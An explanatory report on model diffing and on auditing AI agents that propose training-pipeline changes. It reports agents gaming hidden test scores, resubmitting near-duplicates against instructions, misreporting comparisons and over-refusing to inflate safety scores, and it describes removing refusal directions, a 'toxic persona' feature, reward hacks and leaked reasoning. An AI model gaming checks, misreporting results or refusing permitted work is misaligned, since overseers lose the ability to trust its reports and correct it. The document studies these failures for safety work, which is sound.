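For example, suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and fine-tuning has raised the log-odds of the unwanted one from −9 to −7. Its probability is still only 0.09%, so a tester would rarely see it. With α = 2, the log-odds become −3 and the probability rises to 4.7%. If α is too large, though, the text becomes incoherent.

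Neither method says what the shift means, so researchers often break activations down into features. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to correspond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of them, so that

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction, each f is its strength, and only a few strengths are above zero for any token. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It uses the same strengths for both but gives each model its own directions. If a feature's direction is long in one model and almost zero in the other, the feature seems to belong only to the first.

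A feature that seems exclusive to one model can come from the dictionary instead of the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which every such feature disappeared after a change to how the training objective measured the lengths of the two directions. A difference may also come from text that is unfamiliar to the dictionary. To address this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes continuing to train the base model's dictionary in stages that introduce the new text and the new model separately.

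### Persona features

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest example of diffing applied to a disposition. They wanted to know why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow subject, and used a dictionary of 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts and measured how much each feature's average strength rose.
2. They ranked the features by that increase and kept the top 1,000.
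3. They steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers in the original model. Steering the fine-tuned models the opposite way reduced their misalignment.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features involved sarcasm. The researchers think the model learned many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened the ones likely to give it.

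The feature can also serve as an early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers did not appear until 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

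Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case because they already knew what misbehavior to look for, had prompts that provoked it, and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still in the top 100. But without a test, they would have had to interpret each of those 100 features to find out which ones mattered.

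### Comparing models from separate runs

A new optimizer or initialization needs a new pretraining run, and models from separate runs have no shared internal coordinates. In a simplified network with two layers that only multiply, a rotation R can change the activations without changing the output, because

W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x.

One model might represent "this request is harmful" along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). Subtracting their activations would give (1, −1), which looks like a large change even if the models behave identically.

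Chang and colleagues measured how much these coordinates can differ by comparing models' refusal directions. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Between models from the same pretraining run, the cosine similarity was 0.947 on average, where 1 means the same direction. Between models from different runs on the same data, it was −0.021, so the directions were almost unrelated.

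Removing each of 12 models' own refusal direction raised the average failure rate on plainly harmful requests from 26% to 94%. Removing a direction taken from another run had almost no effect. But after that direction was rotated, using a fit to both models' activations on the same instructions, removing it produced 90% of the original effect on average. The runs therefore seem to have similar refusal mechanisms in different coordinates. The match isn't exact, since some well-aligned directions worked less well than poorly aligned ones, and the fit relied partly on formatting tokens that appear in every prompt.

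A crosscoder doesn't need matching coordinates, because it learns separate directions for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model's own features and compared models from different developers. They found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controlled alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a behavior they hadn't known about beforehand.

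Most of the features the method assigned to a single model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior, so the researchers recommend using it to find leads to check. Some findings also depended on the dictionary's random seed. The Party feature appeared in every run, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two of three runs with the same settings. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that diffing could have caught the GPT-4o problem before release, but nobody has tested that. The GPT-4o update changed post-training, and their method had trouble in early trials comparing base models with fine-tuned versions.

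In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models of different designs from scratch. An ordinary crosscoder labeled many features as shared even though the two models' directions for them had almost no similarity. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. But Chang and colleagues' refusal directions were just as dissimilar before rotation, so low similarity doesn't show that two features have different functions. Steering both models with the feature and comparing the effects would be a better way to check whether they share it.

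Diffing also needs a control, because even two models from the unchanged pipeline will differ internally. A team should first compare these control models with one another and ignore any kind of difference that appears there. A feature deserves attention if it separates all the changed models from all the control models.

For separate runs, starting with the models' answers may be easier because it avoids the coordinate problem. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked to describe how two models' behavior differs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually gave more general descriptions. The team can turn each description into a new test and run it on fresh prompts with every model in both arms.

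## Rules for accepting changes from an agent

An audit with many pretraining runs takes too much compute to repeat for every edit an agent proposes, so a team has to decide which edits need an audit. It also has to keep the agent from learning to pass the tests without improving the model.

### Sorting changes by the audit they need

| Kind of change | Why it might shift behavior | Smallest reasonable audit |
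|---|---|---|
| Code that gives identical outputs | It can't, if the outputs really are identical | Compare the weights bit for bit after a short run |
| Code that changes only rounding | Pretraining takes a different path, but not in any known direction | Compare short runs, then test the finished model as usual |
| Optimizer, schedule and initialization | They change how far and in which directions the weights move | Several runs per arm, including all of post-training |
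| Data order and mixture | They change what the model learns, or what it learns last | The same, with tests after every stage and after an extra round of training |
| Rewards | They decide which behavior training strengthens | The same, plus automated audits and a check for reward-seeking |

If a change leaves the code's outputs identical, it needs no behavior test, because two models with the same weights behave the same way. The comparison of old and new outputs has to use the full model size and the real settings, since some faults appear only under those conditions. The processors also have to run in a mode that always adds numbers in the same order.

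An agent's claim that an edit only makes the code faster isn't enough reason to accept it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reproduces a proposal by a safety researcher who had to avoid the faster attention programs when training Google's Gemma-2. Those programs skip a step that keeps the model's scores within a fixed range, and skipping it corrupts the training loss. An agent could easily describe switching to those programs as a pure speed-up.

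Data mixture ranks high partly because it has already caused a problem in a production pipeline. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a rise in refusals of requests about AI safety research. An imbalance between existing safety datasets had made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. Each example may have looked fine on its own, so reading the data might not have revealed the imbalance.

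The order of the table is a judgment, because no experiment has compared all five kinds of change in one pipeline. The stage at which a change takes effect may matter as much as its kind. Changing the fine-tuning settings shifted attack success by up to 50 points in Kim and colleagues' experiments, while moving safety text from first to last shifted refusal erosion by 15 points in Lu and colleagues' work. The models and tests differed, but a learning rate edit in fine-tuning clearly isn't a minor change. The categories also overlap, since a new schedule can change which data influence the model most.

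A cautious team would give each edit the strictest audit that any part of it calls for, and would audit every post-training edit at least as strictly as a change of data order. It shouldn't let the agent decide which category an edit belongs to.

### What the agents' logs show

A reviewer should also check the claimed saving. The logs that Prime Intellect published from its speedrun project show that Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Much of the improvement in loss comes in that last phase, so the setting that is ahead halfway through may not finish ahead.

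The agents didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tested a new optimizer. Prime Intellect suspects that they abandoned good ideas for this reason, such as SOAP in the first round. SOAP later became part of the record stack. A reviewer should worry more about the opposite mistake, leaving the old method untuned, because it exaggerates the new method's saving.

The agents also misreported comparisons. Claude wrongly stated that Codex had never repeated its novelty-round results with several seeds. Claude had missed the files because their names followed a different pattern. Later, a monitoring agent running Claude gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when both agents had reached about 2,950. It had left out a run that Codex hadn't yet committed to version control. Nobody had told it to exclude uncommitted runs, and the same answer included others.

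Prime Intellect presents these as anecdotes, so they don't show how often such errors happen. They are still a good reason to have a fixed script calculate every comparison from the raw logs, including failed and unfinished runs, instead of relying on an agent's summary.

### Removing what doesn't help

The agents kept adding components, so Prime Intellect had them prune each stack with leave-one-out tests, in which the agent removes one component, retrains the model and checks whether the result gets worse. Pruning took about 5% of all runs. The most thorough round, on Claude's last stack, improved the record by about 20 steps because some components had been harmful. The agent also retuned some settings during that round, which may account for part of the gain.

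Leave-one-out tests can mislead when two components do the same job. Suppose either component alone saves 3% of steps, and both together also save 3%. Removing just one makes no difference, so a team that discards every component that looks useless would discard both and lose the saving. The team should remove one, then test the rest again.

The agent should have to show that each component of a change helps, because a component with no measurable benefit isn't worth even a small risk. Removing components that don't improve the loss also makes the later audit easier, since it leaves fewer possible causes of a shift in behavior, but it doesn't show whether a component affects refusals.

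Pruning is harder when an agent works on post-training, because removing an early round of fine-tuning means repeating all the later ones. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written workflows for preparing data, training and evaluating. This raised the average PostTrainBench score of an agent running GPT-5.4 from 23.21 to 26.94. The agents continued training from their best model so far 322 times and started again from the original model only 133 times. The final model may therefore have gone through many rounds of fine-tuning, each of which could have weakened its refusals. A team should ask for a recipe that reproduces the result from the original model.

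Yu and colleagues also looked at which actions preceded a higher score. A higher score followed in 8 of 26 cases of choosing data that resembled the benchmark, 7 of 31 cases of changing the template that formats the conversation, and only 1 of 35 cases of using DPO or similar methods. In one run on science questions, the early gains came from adding multiple-choice questions and keeping the benchmark's answer format.

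These counts suggest that much of the improvement came from fitting the benchmark, though they don't prove what caused each gain, and a language model did the labeling. Fitting the benchmark is a legitimate way to raise a score and may make the model more useful, but it would be a problem if the score were supposed to measure honesty.

### Whether behavior scores belong in the objective

An agent that sees only the loss has no reason to preserve a model's refusals, so one solution is to include behavior scores in its objective. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, summarized in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests and concealing uncertainty.

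Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeated this cycle:

1. Propose a training method and describe it in writing before seeing any result.
2. Submit the code to a monitor, another model that rejects methods using test data or copying a stronger model.
3. Train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. Receive scores from a separate evaluator on three to five benchmarks, without seeing the test questions.

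For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if any one benchmark lags. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the geometric mean is zero.

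Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 82% for deception and 39% for concealing uncertainty. For each of the ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Petri audits showed less of the bad behavior in almost every comparison, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

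The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150.

The comparison with people was unequal, because the researchers submitted ideas without seeing results or revising their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates the improvement. If 150 edits had no effect on refusals and the trial models' failure rates had a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the best would look about 9 points better than average by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The held-out results are therefore better evidence than the comparison with people.

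### When the score stops measuring the behavior

The same study shows that optimization can easily raise a model's score without a matching change in the disposition the score is meant to measure. In one test, the agents saw only one benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. They closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

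Three larger teams each worked on one refusal benchmark and raised their score on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they couldn't see was close to zero. Refusing everything was also an easy way to raise the score. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

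A check on over-refusal helps, but the search then leads to methods near the limit. When agents worked on ten behaviors at once in a 32-billion-weight model, their best accepted method scored 21.6 and only just passed the over-refusal check, while a rejected method scored 48.0. An efficiency agent would probably also accept as much loss of safety as a refusal limit allows if that made training faster.

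The capability check was also weaker than it sounds. It rejected a method only if the score fell by a statistically significant amount, which at these sample sizes meant roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every winning method passed. A non-inferiority test would have required evidence that the loss was small.

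Towards the end, more optimization did little to improve safety. The original model's Petri score for deception was 7.5 (lower is better), compared with 5.4 for a mid-ranked method and 5.7 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or slowed.

Success in small models may not carry over to a production pipeline either. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude agents easily beat human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the effect of their method disappeared in Anthropic's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment score, close to the released model's 72%, but the agent was optimizing for the Petri audit that produced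 this score. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the gains persist through extensive RL on other tasks, during which refusals can erode.

These results support using behavior scores as an objective when an agent's job is to fix a known fault and several different tests measure that fault. When the agent is looking for faster training, the scores work better as limits. Measuring them in every trial would also be slow, since Prime Intellect's runs already took about 1.4 processor-hours each without any post-training. It makes more sense to test behavior only for the few edits that remain after pruning, using tests the agent hasn't been optimizing for.

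The agent shouldn't design those tests either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage it, because much of the work consists of tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that already had benchmarks, so their success doesn't answer the argument.

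### Keeping tests hidden

Hiding a test's questions offers limited protection if agents can still see their scores. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes experiments at the research organization Arcadia Impact in which four to six Claude agents submitted work to a leaderboard. The test data were hidden, but the agents saw a score after each submission. One agent gave up on the public test and optimized the hidden score directly. Another decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance. The researcher in charge had initially reported that the run went well.

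Telling the agent not to do this may not help. A commenter on the post told Claude that only its scores on a second hidden test counted, and that it would never see them. Claude still spent the last 13 of its 20 submissions on versions of one algorithm with different random seeds.

The same thing could happen with a refusal audit. If an edit whose harm exactly equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing one audit, submitting it ten times with new seeds raises the chance that it passes at least once to 40%. The team should therefore choose the seeds, count near-duplicates as the same proposal and limit each proposal to one audit.

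| What the agent sees | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test names and scores, but no questions | Chen and colleagues' main benchmarks | The agent can fit the format or resubmit until it gets lucky |
| Scores on a hidden test after every submission | Arcadia Impact's leaderboard | The hidden test becomes the target |
| No results from the hidden test | Chen and colleagues' held-out benchmarks | People can still overuse it when choosing a winner |
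| No results, and nobody develops fixes against it | Anthropic's final audits and monitoring | Test material can leak into training data |

Chen and colleagues used the operating system's file permissions to keep the agents away from the held-out data. Because they used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to examine further, they treat only Petri as the final test for those methods. They also monitored for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a better score, and only one case reached the top three.

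Anthropic describes a stricter arrangement for its own models. When an audit finds a problem, researchers build a small separate test that reproduces it and develop the fix against that test. They take the training data for the fix from a third source and never train against the original audit. This policy depends on the system that enforces it. In August 2026, Anthropic published Claude's review of the company's latest risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review found that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

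### One change from proposal to decision

An invented example shows how these rules might work. An agent proposes raising AdamW's second beta, which sets how slowly the running average of squared gradients decays, from 0.95 to 0.98 during pretraining. In the agent's trials, the model reaches the same loss in 3% fewer steps. The team's next production run would take a million processor-hours, so the change would save about 30,000 processor-hours.

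To propose a change, the agent submits the exact code, the predicted saving and the logs of all its runs. Its stack contains four other edits, which the team removes because they contribute almost nothing in leave-one-out tests.

To check the saving, the team retunes the old pipeline's learning rate and lets every run finish its schedule. It has decided to reject the edit without a behavior audit if the saving falls below 1%. The saving remains 3%. This check takes 2,000 processor-hours.

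**Stopping rule.** The team sets a margin of 5 points for each of four behaviors. It will train six models per arm, each with a billion weights, and six more per arm if the first results are unclear. Checking the results twice gives a harmful edit two chances to pass, so the team allows a 2.5% risk of accepting one at each check instead of 5%. It will reject the edit at the first check if any behavior is at least 5 points worse, and at the second if the upper confidence limit on how much any behavior worsens is still above 5 points.

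Each model costs 800 processor-hours to train and test. The models in the changed arm train for 3% fewer steps, so the arms match on loss. The team gets these results, in percentage points:

| Behavior | Worsening, 6 per arm | Upper limit | Worsening, 12 per arm | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 1.2 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| The same, after an extra round of training | 1.5 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
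| Refusing harmless requests | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Guessing instead of admitting ignorance | 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

At the first look, no behavior is 5 points worse, but three of the upper limits are above the margin, so the team continues. At the second look, all four limits are below it and the edit passes. (The limits assume standard deviations of 3.44, 4, 4.51 and 3 points between models. The first and third come from Chang and colleagues' measurements, and the other two are guesses.)

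The 24 models take 19,200 processor-hours, which brings the audit's total to 21,200 and leaves a net saving of 8,800 on the first production run. Later runs save the full 3%, and the control models can be reused in other audits. For a run of 15,000 processor-hours, the edit would save only 450, so the audit would use 47 times as much compute as the edit saved. A team that trains models of that size should turn down small speed-ups or audit several together.

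Restoring the old setting takes minutes, but it doesn't repair a model that has already finished pretraining. Repeating the production run would take a million processor-hours. On the first run, the edit is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 0.9% chance of having to start again (8,800 processor-hours saved divided by a million). An audit of small models can't establish that the risk is that low.

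The team first accepts the edit for a smaller production model, where a repeat would cost a tenth as much. It keeps the old settings and control models, and writes down the range of failure rates it expects. If the finished model falls outside that range, the team holds the release and repeats post-training with several seeds. If the rates are still outside the range, it returns to the old setting. If they are within it, the larger run can use the new setting.

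### What laboratories disclose

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Engineers choose the work, review the edits and decide what to merge. The figure covers all kinds of code, so it doesn't show how many edits changed how models train.

According to Anthropic's April risk update, the company checks RL tasks before training for rewards that a model could exploit or that don't match the instructions. This check found many problems but missed some, and Anthropic hasn't measured how well it works. During training, automated monitors read the model's attempts. In a test, a key part of this system caught about 90% of known reward hacks. One hack it didn't reliably catch was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

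These safeguards check for bad tasks and bad behavior during training. A new optimizer setting might cause neither but still make refusals easier to lose later, so a team would need a controlled comparison to detect that effect.

Even errors in the reward code can last a long time. Anthropic found that a fault had exposed the model's private reasoning to the code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. The fault had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a separate, smaller error had already exposed reasoning during Opus 4.6's training, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

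According to a news summary on Webull, Anthropic estimated in its August report that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to reduce this to below 0.1%. The company also found that a data bug had trained Mythos 5 to imitate some bad behavior that it was supposed to learn to flag, and fixed the bug during training.
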